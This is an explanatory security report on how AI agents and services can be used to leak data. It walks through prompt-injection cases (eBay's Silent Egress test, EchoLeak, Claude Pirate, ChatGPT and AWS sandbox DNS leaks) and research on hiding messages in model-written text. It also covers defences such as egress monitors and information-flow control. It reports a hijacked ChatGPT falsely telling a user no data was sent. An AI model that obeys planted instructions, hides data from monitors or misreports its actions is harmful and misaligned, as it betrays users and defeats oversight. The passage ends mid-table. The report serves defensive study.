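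Providers are also making these patterns harder to read. After McDonald and Bar Or reported their findings, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding random padding to their answers. In a test on one model, the padding lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, and the researchers judged that the attack probably no longer posed a practical risk there. The padding that protects users from eavesdroppers also hides the same information from a company's own security team.

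### One infection among 10,000 machines

An accurate detector can still raise so many false alarms that its only correct alert is hard to find. As an invented example, suppose a company has 10,000 machines, one of which is infected, and its detector checks every machine once a day. The detector has a 90% chance of flagging the infected machine and a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each clean machine.

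On an average day the detector wrongly flags about 100 of the 9,999 clean machines. It correctly flags the infected one 0.9 times. The share of alerts that are correct is therefore:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 100) ≈ 0.9%

Analysts would have to examine about 112 alerts for each correct one. At 20 minutes per alert, reviewing a day's alerts would take more than 33 hours.

Improving the 90% detection rate would barely help. With a 1% false-alarm rate, even a detector that never missed the infection would produce about 101 alerts for each correct one. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would help much more, leaving ten false alarms a day and about 12 alerts for each correct one. Canale and Soulis saw no false alarms in nine harmless workloads, but either rate would usually produce that result, so their test can't show which one a company would face.

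The Whisper Leak result has a similar weakness. McDonald and Bar Or had at most 11,716 unrelated questions for each model, but projected their results to a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one they wanted to find. A single false alarm among their unrelated questions would have cut the projected share of correct alerts from 100% to less than 20%. They warn readers to interpret the projection conservatively.

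Analysts' workload should fall after the first few days, because many false alarms come from the same programs. Once an analyst confirms that a nightly script has a good reason to call OpenAI, the company can stop flagging it. The exception needs to be narrow, because SesameOp's attackers hid among developers' tools, where a broad exception would have covered them.

A second check can also reduce false alarms. Suppose analysts look only at flagged programs that also run from an unusual folder, and that this removes 95% of the false alarms while keeping 90% of the correct ones. They would then review about seven alerts for each correct one, down from 112. The gain will be smaller if the same legitimate programs tend to fail both checks. Talos's advice to look for unusual combinations of behaviour follows the same logic.

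The company could also start with the machines where an AI connection is hardest to explain. If it has 200 servers with no business reason to use AI, the original detector would raise about two false alarms a day on them. If one of those servers were infected, analysts would examine roughly three alerts for each correct one. They would miss an infected laptop, but they could investigate every alert.

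## Silent Egress: AI agents tricked into leaking through permitted requests

A hijacked agent can leak a company's data without malware, because its owner has already given it access to email or files and permission to use the network. An attacker only has to put instructions where the agent will read them.

A strange program inside the victim's network exposed GRIDTIDE and SesameOp, but an attack through a tricked agent removes that clue. The agent may not even run on the victim's machines. ChatGPT and Claude can run code on their providers' servers, so the request that leaks the data may never cross the victim's network.

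Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025), a blogger's note on a research report of the same name, calls the conditions for such a leak a "lethal trifecta": the system can read private data, it reads text that an attacker can write, and it can send data out. The first two are hard to give up, because an assistant that can't read email or web pages isn't much use. Developers also can't rely on the model to ignore planted instructions. OpenAI has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully solved", according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026). Preventing leaks therefore depends heavily on controlling how the system can send data out.

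### The eBay experiment

In February 2026, four researchers at eBay published *Silent Egress*, which measured how often one agent leaked secrets (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026). They built an assistant that fetched any page a user mentioned and put its text into the model's input, along with the user's request and some invented secrets. The model was qwen2.5:7b, a small open-weight model running on their own equipment. In every run, the user asked for a summary of a page.

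The pages contained instructions to send a secret, either whole or in four pieces, to a server that the researchers controlled. The researchers put the instructions in one of four places: the page's title, its description (which people don't normally see), its main text or the text of a link. The agent reached the page either directly or through redirects. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

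In 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%), the agent sent a request to the researchers' server. In 95% of those cases, the summary it gave the user looked harmless, so a safety check limited to the agent's visible answer would have missed about 402 of them.

When the instructions asked for the whole secret, their position made little difference, and the agent contacted the server in 238 of 240 runs. Asking for it in four pieces lowered the number to 185 of 240, probably because a small model had more steps to get wrong. But the pieces were harder to recognise. The first request contained sensitive data in 26% of these runs, compared with 97% when the agent sent the secret whole.

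The 88% figure counts requests that reached the server, not stolen secrets. Lan and colleagues define a measure of how often all four pieces arrived but don't report its value. Some of the 185 runs may have delivered nothing an attacker could use, and the low 26% may partly reflect failed attempts rather than well-hidden ones.

### Which defences helped

The researchers then tested each defence 30 times on one of the easiest combinations for the attacker, with instructions in the page's main text and the secret sent whole.

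| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to leak | Runs in which a request got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Telling the model to ignore instructions in web pages | 20 | 20 |
| Labelling web text as untrusted | 30 | 30 |
| Both of these | 17 | 17 |
| Allowing only listed domains | 30 | 0 |
| Blocking suspicious web addresses | 25 | 0 |
| Blocking requests with sensitive keywords | 7 | 0 |
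| Blocking requests with random-looking text | 0 | 0 |
| All of the above | 0 | 0 |

Warning the model helped somewhat, but it still leaked in most runs. Labelling the web text had no clear effect on its own, since the difference between 20 and 17 leaks could easily be chance. With the list of allowed domains, the agent still tried to leak in all 30 runs, but the list blocked every attempt because it checks each request after the model has produced it.

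The other filters are harder to judge. The filter for suspicious addresses looked for certain telltale words, including one the researchers used in their own test addresses, whereas an attacker would presumably choose a less suspicious name.

Attempts fell from 30 to seven with one of the two content filters and to none with the other. This is odd because both filters inspect a request after the model has written it, so neither should affect how many attempts the model makes. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking text while the filter was active, but they describe no way for the model to detect the filter. Until somebody explains or repeats this result, it is weak evidence for content filtering.

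### What a small local test can't settle

Lan and colleagues say they deliberately made the test favourable to the attacker. The secret was already in the model's input, the system prompt contained little besides the format for tool calls, and the web text reached the model unfiltered. A commercial product would probably do better on all three counts. But the planted instructions were simple and a determined attacker would write better ones, so the researchers call their success rates a lower bound. The rates can't be a lower bound for products with stronger protections. The 88% is the result for this agent and shouldn't be read as an estimate for Copilot or ChatGPT.

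"Silent Egress" didn't test commercial products because doing so might have broken the terms of service. It argues that larger models could be more vulnerable, since they follow instructions and use tools more reliably. That is plausible, but larger models have also had more training in refusing suspicious requests, and an experiment with one small model can't show which effect is stronger.

The experiment also included 120 runs with harmless pages, and the agent never contacted the attacker's server. This confirms that the planted instructions caused the leaks. It doesn't show how often a network monitor would raise false alarms, because a harmless page gave the agent no reason to contact that server. A real defender doesn't know the attacker's address in advance and has to pick out one bad request from many ordinary ones.

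The domain list was also easy to test successfully, because the researchers chose an attacker's server that was clearly outside it. They warn that a real attacker could go through a hacked legitimate site or a redirect on a trusted one. In several commercial products, researchers found that the provider itself had left open a route for data to leave.

### EchoLeak: out through Microsoft Teams

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. In January 2025, Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, found a flaw that let an outsider steal some of this material by sending an employee an email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains the flaw, which the team named EchoLeak.

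The email contained instructions that got past Microsoft's prompt injection filter. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with genuine documents. It followed the instructions and put sensitive data into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser automatically tried to load the image, so the employee didn't have to click anything.

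Microsoft had tried to prevent such leaks by allowing Copilot's page to load images only from approved domains, most of them Microsoft's own. But one of these domains belonged to Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, and would fetch an outside address on request. The browser sent the data to Teams, which passed it to the researchers' server. Teams acted as a relay, as Copilot and Grok did in Check Point's experiment, but this leak involved no malware.

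The attack could reach anything in Copilot's input at the time, including the conversation, retrieved emails and files. According to Ravia, a company's administrators had no setting that would have prevented it.

Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that the company attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Aim Labs waited until June to publish. Customers didn't have to install anything, because Microsoft runs the service.

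Microsoft told Goldman that no customers were affected, and its own disclosure said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft was in a good position to check, since the data would have passed through its own Teams servers, but neither article explains how it checked. *EchoLeak*, an academic case study by Reddy and Gujral, calls the flaw the first "real-world" exploit of its type. "Real-world" here means that the product was in commercial use, not that criminals exploited the flaw.

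Willison saw less novelty in EchoLeak, describing it as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. It is still a good example of how a list of approved domains can fail. Microsoft's list worked as written, but a service on it could send data to destinations outside the list.

### Name lookups from code sandboxes

Many assistants can write and run small programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. Providers run this code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to have little or no access to the internet. Even if an attacker hijacks the agent, the sandbox should prevent data from leaving. In 2026 researchers described the same gap in sandboxes run by OpenAI and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business.

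Both sandboxes blocked ordinary connections but allowed name lookups. Before a program connects to a website, it normally uses the domain name system (DNS) to turn the site's name into a numerical address. The lookup can travel through several servers until it reaches one responsible for that domain. An attacker who owns the domain can run that last server, receive data carried in the lookup and send commands back in the reply. This technique is much older than AI agents. The providers had allowed lookups because the sandboxes used them in normal operation.

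Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (30 March 2026) covers the OpenAI case. The attack began when a user pasted in a malicious prompt or opened a malicious GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT that anyone can build and share. From then on, ChatGPT could leak the user's messages, text from uploaded files and its own conclusions.

In one demonstration, a GPT posed as a personal doctor. The user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms, and the researchers' server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment. ChatGPT normally asks for approval before a GPT sends data to an outside service, but no request appeared. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT replied that it hadn't. A model's conclusions can be more useful to an attacker than the original file, and they are much smaller, so they are easier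 to send through a low-bandwidth channel.

Check Point Research also used the path to run commands inside the sandbox and get the results back, bypassing the model and its safeguards. The sandbox was then much like any infected machine under an attacker's control, except that it belonged to OpenAI and the user's employer could not inspect it.

OpenAI had already identified the underlying problem and finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the problem maliciously.

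AWS handled its case less smoothly. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lets companies build their own agents, and its code interpreter had a sandbox mode that AWS advertised as "complete isolation with no external access". Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that code in this mode could send data out and receive commands through name lookups. AWS then changed its documentation to say that the sandbox performs these lookups. The sandbox needed them to reach Amazon's own storage service.

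The data at risk depended on the permissions the customer had given the agent. Unit 42 argues that customers who believed the sandbox was sealed would give the agent permissions they would never give to code with internet access. The security company BeyondTrust (2026), which reported the weakness first, found that AWS's starter settings let the agent read every file in the customer's storage and every password or key in the customer's secrets manager.

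By BeyondTrust's account, AWS took more than seven months to close the path. BeyondTrust reported the problem to AWS on 1 September 2025. AWS deployed a fix in November, withdrew it within weeks, and said in December that it would change the documentation instead. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and Unit 42 followed on 7 April. AWS closed the path on 15 April, and BeyondTrust now says that data can no longer leave this way.

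Before that, AWS had recommended VPC mode, which places the agent's code inside a private network the customer controls, for customers who needed complete isolation. Gebala reports in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* that this mode leaked name lookups too, and Unit 42 passes on AWS's advice to add a DNS firewall to filter them. Switching modes without adding the firewall might therefore have made a company no safer.

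Neither Unit 42 nor BeyondTrust reports any real abuse. Unit 42 ran its own code in the sandbox, so its test doesn't show how easily an attacker could hijack an agent built on AgentCore. BeyondTrust did show how a data file with planted instructions could get such code into the sandbox.

### Claude: a leak to another customer's account

In October 2025, security researcher Johann Rehberger found a way to make Claude send a user's data to another Anthropic customer. This case is the most relevant to AI services as covert channels because the data was sent to the AI provider itself.

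Anthropic had recently let Claude's code sandbox use the network. The default setting allowed only a short list of domains, mainly ones where programmers download software. The list also included Anthropic's own API, according to Rehberger's account of the attack, *Claude Pirate* (Embrace The Red).

In Rehberger's demonstration, a user asked Claude to summarise a document containing planted instructions. Claude copied the user's most recent conversation into a file and uploaded it through the Files API, the part of Anthropic's service that stores customers' files. The instructions supplied the attacker's API key, so the file went to the attacker's account, where the attacker could open it.

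Claude could upload several files of up to 30 megabytes each, far more data than Check Point could fit into the web links it used with Copilot and Grok. An attacker could also have targeted other data, because Claude can read whatever a user has connected to it, including documents in Google's office services.

The attack worked the first time, but Claude then refused repeatedly, partly because the key in the planted text looked suspicious. Rehberger had to keep revising the instructions until they worked again. This is some reason not to assume that the 88% from the eBay experiment would carry over to a larger model. It also shows that a refusal gives little protection when the attacker can keep trying.

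### Why allowing only Anthropic's domain didn't help

A list of allowed domains controls which organisation receives a request. In this case, legitimate and malicious requests both went to Anthropic, and only the account differed. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, notes that Anthropic had restricted Claude's traffic to listed domains to protect users against this kind of theft.

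The case also makes the eBay results less reassuring. The domain list stopped all 30 leaks there because the attacker's server wasn't on it. If the attacker had collected the secrets in an account with a listed company, the rule would have let all 30 through.

SesameOp's operators had to install a backdoor before they could use OpenAI in a similar way, whereas Rehberger needed only a document. The code ran in Anthropic's sandbox, so the victim's employer would not have seen the upload on its network, and tenant restrictions at the employer's proxy would not have stopped it.

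The planted instructions have to contain the attacker's API key, so anyone who finds the document can report the key, and revoking it still shuts down the channel.

Rehberger proposed letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account, which would have blocked his attack. This might inconvenience some developers who have good reason to test code with a key from another account, but most people who ask Claude to summarise a document would never notice.

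Rehberger reported the problem to Anthropic on 25 October, and within about an hour the company closed his report as out of scope, treating it as a question of model safety. Five days later it told him that such flaws were in scope and that it had made a mistake in its process. Anthropic had already warned in its documentation that attackers could trick Claude into sending out data, and had advised users to watch what Claude was doing and stop it if necessary, but few people will do that for a routine summary. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*, network access was on by default in some plans, so many users may not have known there was anything to watch.

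The flaw was still open the following January. Two days after Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, the security company PromptArmor showed that an attacker could use the same flaw to copy users' files to their own account. PromptArmor said Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw but not fixed it. There appears to be no later public statement that Anthropic has fixed it, and no report that anyone has used it in a real attack.

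Check Point Research reported in September 2026 that data could leak between OpenAI customers too, because the code sandboxes of different ChatGPT accounts could exchange information through an internal service for distributing software. In the demonstration, planted instructions made a victim's session fetch email from a connected Gmail account and pass it to the attacker's session. The transfer took place entirely inside OpenAI's systems, and the attacker didn't need a server or an API key.

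eSecurity Planet reports that OpenAI has shut down the internal service involved. Its article describes the researchers' demonstration but mentions no real victims. While the service was running, no rule on a company's own network could have stopped the transfer. Customers could, however, limit the data ChatGPT could reach, either by disconnecting Gmail or by using a setting that makes ChatGPT ask for approval before a connected app does anything.

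## A monitor for outgoing agent traffic, and other ways to confine agents

To prevent a leak like the one from Claude to another customer's account, a company could approve accounts as well as domains, and add a filter that blocks anything resembling a password or a client record. A hijacked agent could still leak data in a request that passes both checks. For example, if the agent is allowed to post updates to a chat channel that its company shares with a supplier, it could post a routine, accurate update and encode a password in the spacing between the words. The update would pass because the channel is on the approved list and the filter would find no password in the text.

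The program in Lampson's 1973 paper hid information in a bill in much the same way. An agent has many more places to hide information, because it constantly writes text and may also send images and audio.

### Rewriting what the agent sends

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) proposes a way to narrow this gap. A reference monitor is a checkpoint that a program can't avoid or tamper with, and it is small enough to analyse thoroughly. Metere's monitor is part of the software that runs the agent, and outgoing messages pass through it after the model writes them. Metere assumes that an attacker already controls what the agent writes and when it sends it, and knows how the monitor works, but doesn't control the machine it runs on.

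The monitor can let a message through, rewrite it, delay it or block it. It relies mainly on rewriting. Metere argues that detection alone will fail, because researchers have designed hidden messages that no statistical test can tell from ordinary text. The monitor therefore removes variations that an attacker could use to hide data. It deletes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters, evens out spacing and punctuation, puts structured data into a standard order and replaces synonyms with one standard word. In an optional stage, a language model rephrases the whole message.

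The timing of messages can carry information too, so the monitor can release them at fixed intervals. It also estimates how much hidden data each message could hold and deducts that amount from a budget for the destination. When the budget runs out, the monitor delays or blocks further suspicious messages.

The monitor slightly coarsens the colours in images and strips audio of sounds that people can't hear. No filter can reliably distinguish real audio from data encoded as audible tones, so the monitor treats all media as suspect unless an approved program has signed it.

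### What the tests measured

Metere built 15 covert channels to test the monitor. Each had a sender that hid random bits in a harmless-looking payload and a receiver that tried to recover them from whatever got through. He measured the leak as mutual information, the amount that a recovered bit Y reveals about the hidden bit X:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) ÷ (p(x) p(y))]

The result is 1 if the receiver recovers every bit and 0 if it does no better than guessing.

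With every stage on, the monitor cut the leak to zero on 14 of the 15 channels, including all the text channels. But new customers start with a gentler default, which rewrites a message only where Metere thinks the reader will lose nothing. The default stopped data hidden in invisible characters, look-alike letters and the order of structured data, but let through everything hidden in spacing, punctuation, synonyms and blocks of encoded text. Metere reports that the default reduced leaks by an average of 60.2% across eleven channels, but he lists results for only nine, which average about 56%.

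The default did flag every message that got through. Metere doesn't report how often ordinary messages set off the same flags, so a company can't tell from this result whether its analysts could keep up.

Each 100% result also covers only one sender and one receiver, so a better-designed pair might succeed where this one failed. Metere ran only 20 trials for each result in the main text test. The monitor's synonym list evidently covered the words his sender used, but an attacker could choose others. Having a model rephrase the text should catch more, but he didn't measure this because a model's output varies. He also works for Enclawed, whose product includes the monitor.

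Even at full strength, the monitor left one channel open. An agent that sends a series of images can vary their overall brightness, and the monitor can't make them all equally bright without ruining them. By default it limits each image to eight brightness levels, or 3 bits, so sending a 128-bit encryption key would take 43 images. An agent can also always convey one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

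Metere didn't measure how many tasks an agent could still complete behind the monitor, which is the paper's most serious omission. Sending messages at fixed intervals slows down a conversation, and replacing words with synonyms could introduce errors into a contract or a quotation. Even the mild default may damage some text, because in Metere's example it deletes an invisible character used in ordinary Persian spelling.

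The monitor protects only the traffic that passes through it. It checks the text of a message but not its metadata, and it would presumably have missed the DNS lookups that leaked data from OpenAI's and Amazon's code sandboxes.

### Tracking who may read the data

Data-flow tracking attaches labels to data when an agent first reads it and carries them over to anything the agent derives from it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system of this kind. One label records whether the data comes from a trusted source, and another records who may read it. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

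Ordinary program code checks the labels before each tool call, so a hijacked model can't override the check. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain the rule for outgoing data in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. The agent may send data to people who are allowed to read it, and to anyone else only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it. A user can therefore still share a confidential document on purpose.

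In the shared chat channel example, this rule would block the update if the agent had read a stranger's email and a confidential file before writing it. The block would apply whether the password was in the words or in the spaces, because the label covers the whole message. Metere objects that data passes through a model in ways no tracking system can follow. FIDES avoids this problem by treating everything the model writes as affected by everything it has read, which is safe but restricts a lot of harmless text.

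FIDES can reduce that drawback by keeping an untrusted email out of the main model's input. The main model sees only a placeholder, which it can pass to a tool. A second model with no tools can read the email and return an answer in a fixed format. CaMeL, a related design by Debenedetti and colleagues, is stricter because the agent's plan can't depend on anything it finds while carrying out the task. FIDES lets the main model open the email but then limits what the agent may do.

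With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. Costa and colleagues found that practical attacks still worked when they turned the rules off, so hiding the text was not enough by itself.

Kolluri and colleagues report that systems like these complete up to 30% fewer AgentDojo tasks than unprotected agents, but they note that the protected agent works alone while the unprotected one in effect has a person approving everything it asks to do. Their own system, Prudentia, gives the model the rules that apply so that it can plan around them. It completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help, and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals overall. If an email lists ten errands, for example, the user can approve the email once instead of approving each errand.

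The guarantee depends on somebody labelling the data and writing the rules correctly. It also covers only data that the agent puts into a request, not what an outsider could infer from when the agent acts, though Metere's fixed intervals would help with that. Microsoft has added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of such systems, also describes trackers from 2026, including Agent-Sentry, which checks whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive parts of a tool call.

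A company can also turn Willison's "lethal trifecta" into a cruder rule for the whole agent, which may not send anything out if it holds private data and reads text from outsiders. This rule needs no labels and works however well an attacker hides the data. But the company has to be sure it has blocked every outgoing channel, including DNS lookups.

### Asking a person

Many agents ask for permission before doing anything risky, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so Anthropic also tested whether people would catch dangerous ones. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, in each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused only 13.6% of these commands. They refused about 17% early in a session and about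 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic now uses a classifier to make most of these decisions, and it blocked 89% of the same commands. The company designed it never to approve sending code or secrets outside, so users who want to do that have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The testers might have been more careful with their own projects, and Anthropic was testing its own product, but these are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

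Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks that included data theft. It missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements. In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier helps, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it.

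None of these tests covered hidden data. A person who checked the chat update before the agent posted it would probably see nothing wrong.

### What coding agents can reach by default

A sandbox with a list of approved domains is the usual way to confine a coding agent. In the eBay experiment, such a list blocked every leak Lan and colleagues tested it against. Default settings are very different from company to company, as OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, Anthropic's *Cloud environments* and Cursor's documentation show.

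| Product | Network access by default | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Codex in the cloud (May 2026) | None while the agent works | Setup scripts have full access before it starts |
| Codex on the user's machine | None for commands in the standard sandbox | The user can switch access on |
| Claude Code in the cloud (November 2026) | Software download sites and other listed domains | GitHub and connected apps use separate routes |
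| Claude Code on the user's machine (October 2026) | The sandbox is off | Even when on, it covers only shell commands |
| Cursor's cloud agents (April 2026) | Open internet access | The customer can restrict it |

When a user turns on Claude Code's local sandbox, the list of approved domains starts empty, and the user or the classifier normally decides whether to allow each new one. According to Anthropic, the list doesn't apply to Claude's tool for fetching web pages, which follows separate permission rules. A company that wants one boundary around everything has to run all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine.

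The local sandbox doesn't inspect the contents of encrypted traffic either. Anthropic and Docker, which makes software for isolating programs, warn that approving a domain as broad as GitHub's can allow data to be stolen through it. Codex's optional list of common programming sites includes GitHub. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) likewise warns that a hijacked agent can send sensitive data in a plausible email if the sandbox permits email.

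Codex customers can also limit the agent to requests that fetch data, which blocks ordinary uploads. The agent could still put a secret in the address of a page it fetches, so the limit works best with a short list of allowed domains.

### ChatGPT's link check and Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how ChatGPT guards against agents leaking secrets in web addresses. ChatGPT opens an address automatically only if an independent web crawler has already found that exact address in public. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so an address that an agent has just filled with somebody's data shouldn't be in its index. If the address isn't there, ChatGPT tries another site or warns the user.

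OpenAI decided against relying on a list of trusted sites, partly because trusted sites can redirect elsewhere and partly because a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would stop reading them. When ChatGPT asks for approval, it can show the information it is about to send, according to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, so the user has something specific to judge. The check can still leak a little information through the choice of which public page to open.

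Lockdown Mode goes further, but it is optional. Willison (2026), who approved of it, reports that OpenAI began offering it to personal accounts in June 2026. When it is on, ChatGPT can read only saved copies of web pages, according to the December version of OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*. The setting also turns off agent mode and deep research, which produces long reports from many sources, and stops ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis.

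Lockdown Mode aims to stop data from leaving. It doesn't prevent prompt injection, because a saved page or an uploaded file can still contain planted instructions. Users can still upload files and share conversations, and the setting has no effect on Codex's network access. In company-managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically disable every connected app, so data may still get out if an administrator leaves a risky one on. OpenAI advises against letting apps write anything an outsider might be able to see.

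### An assistant that reads email and browses the web

Suppose an assistant can read a user's mailbox, open any web page and send email without asking. Each control removes one of these permissions, so the assistant can do less useful work for the user.

| Control | Permission removed | Task lost |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved sites | Opening any other site | Reading a new supplier's website |
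| Link check | Opening an address that isn't already public without asking | Following a personal booking link unattended |
| Saved pages only | Contacting live websites | Checking whether a train is late |
| Human approval | Sending email without asking | Answering routine messages overnight |
| Ban on sending anything out | Contacting anyone but the user | Replying to a customer |
| CaMeL | Changing the plan after reading an email | Working through a list of errands in an email |
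| FIDES | Sending private data to a new recipient because of untrusted text | Forwarding a contract to a lawyer named in an email |
| Metere's monitor at full strength | Choosing the exact form and timing of a message | Sending a quotation word for word, at once |

Now suppose an outsider emails the user instructions telling the assistant to send a confidential contract to an unknown address. The three web controls don't help, because the contract leaves by email. Human approval works if the user reads the prompt carefully. CaMeL, FIDES and the ban would block the message. Metere's monitor would probably let through a contract sent openly, unless the company had marked it as sensitive.

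If the instructions told the assistant to put part of the contract in a web address instead, the link check should catch it. An assistant limited to saved pages would have no live site to send the text to. The list of approved sites would also block this unless the attacker could collect data from a site on the list.

A mailbox contains both private data and text from strangers, so taking away web browsing alone doesn't break the lethal trifecta. The assistant would also have to stop sending email, which is a lot to give up. Limiting it to saved web pages and using FIDES to control who receives each email would preserve more of its usefulness. It could still look up background information and reply to colleagues who are allowed to read the material, but the user would have to look up train times themselves.

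## Research on hidden messages in AI-written text

A language model can hide a password in an ordinary-looking paragraph, and under some conditions nobody can detect it from the text alone. This supports Metere's decision to rewrite an agent's outgoing messages instead of relying on detection. But the methods with the best guarantees need more control over the model than a customer of a hosted service may have, and the attackers in recorded cases had easier ways to move data.

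### The prisoners' problem

In 1983 Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners, Alice and Bob, who want to plan an escape. A warden reads every letter they exchange and will punish them at the first sign of a secret message. Encryption alone would give them away, so Alice has to hide her message in a letter that looks innocent. Researchers usually assume that the warden knows the hiding method but not the secret key that Alice and Bob share.

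Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's job as a statistical test. The warden sees a letter and has to decide whether it came from the ordinary kind or the kind with a message inside. The difficulty depends on how far apart the two kinds are, which Cachin measured with a quantity called relative entropy:

D(C‖S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) ÷ P_S(x)]

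Here x is a possible letter, P_C(x) is its probability among ordinary letters, and P_S(x) is its probability among letters that carry a message. The sum runs over every possible letter. D is zero if the two sets of probabilities match exactly, and it grows as they become more different.

Suppose each of Alice's ordinary letters is a single word, "yes" half the time and "no" half the time. When she is hiding something, she writes "yes" three quarters of the time. D is then about 0.21 bits. Cachin proved that a warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner must miss at least 2^(−D) of the hidden messages, which is 87% here.

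Alice becomes easier to detect as she writes more letters. Over 50 independent letters, the differences add up to about 10.4 bits, and the lowest possible miss rate falls below 0.1%. A slightly imperfect method may therefore be safe for one message but not for an implant that reports every hour. If D is exactly zero, however, more letters don't help the warden.

Encrypted text looks like random characters, so Cachin's formula rates it as perfectly hidden among them, but he acknowledged that "no warden would allow the prisoners" to send random characters. SesameOp's operators did not face this restriction, since they could leave encrypted messages with OpenAI without disguising them as prose.

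### Perfect hiding, and what it assumes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every candidate token a probability, and software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. To hide a message in the text, steganography replaces the random pick with one that depends on the message. A recipient who has the same model and the key can recover the message from the chosen tokens.

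Early methods of this kind slightly changed how often each word appeared, and the warden could measure that change. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022) showed how to avoid this in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*. Good encryption makes a message look random, so the encrypted message can replace the random numbers the software would otherwise have used. They proved that a method is perfectly secure exactly when it pairs encrypted messages with texts without changing the overall probabilities of either. Mathematicians call such a pairing a coupling.

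The researchers tested their method with 80-bit messages and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The remaining difference between ordinary text and text containing a hidden message was no larger than the computer's rounding error.

If the proof's conditions hold, no person, statistical test or AI model, however capable, can do better than guess whether a text contains a hidden message by examining it. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn had already proposed a slightly weaker standard in 2002, which requires only that no test can tell the difference in a practical amount of time. Ordinary cryptography relies on the same kind of guarantee.

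The conditions are demanding, though. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that their warden only reads, so the text must reach Bob unaltered. Alice and Bob must also know the exact probabilities of ordinary text, which nobody knows for human writing. The proof guarantees that text carrying a hidden message matches the model's normal output, but not that this output resembles what Alice's colleagues expect from her. For example, a rambling GPT-2 essay would look strange in an email to the accounts department, even if the message in it were perfectly hidden.

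AI services come closer than most places to meeting the last condition. People expect model-written text in a chatbot's reply or an agent's report, so the sender doesn't have to imitate a person.

### Tests with open models

Yan and Murawaki (2026), in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, showed that perfect hiding no longer has to be slow or wasteful. They used GPT-2, OPT-1.3b and Llama-2-7b, which anyone can download. Their method hid 3.57 to 5.93 bits per token, close to the theoretical limit for each model, and handled messages of up to 8,192 bits.

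They then trained classifiers to separate these texts from the same models' ordinary output. The classifiers were right between 47.7% and 52.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Three human readers did no better, at 46.6% to 50.6%.

These results match the proof's predictions and are good evidence that the software works as intended. They provide little evidence about whether the text would pass as ordinary writing in a real company, because the tests compared it only with random output from the same model, which is old.

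Other researchers have prioritized capacity, as in *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (Norelli and Bronstein, 2025). Norelli and Bronstein judged their results by how meaningful the cover text looked and deliberately offered no formal model of the method's security. The cover text might fool a reader, but there is no guarantee that it would pass a statistical test.

### What a customer of a hosted model can do

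All of this work assumes that the sender controls how the model picks its words. A customer of a hosted model may only be able to send a prompt and receive finished text, while the provider's software picks the words. An attacker who hijacks somebody else's agent has even less control. The 2022 proof doesn't apply to either of them.

Attackers may still be able to ask the model to hide something. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model received a harmless task, a short phrase to hide and one of six rules for hiding it. The same model then received the resulting text and the rule and tried to recover the phrase.

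| Model | Texts | Phrases recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2,400 | 2,140 (89%) |
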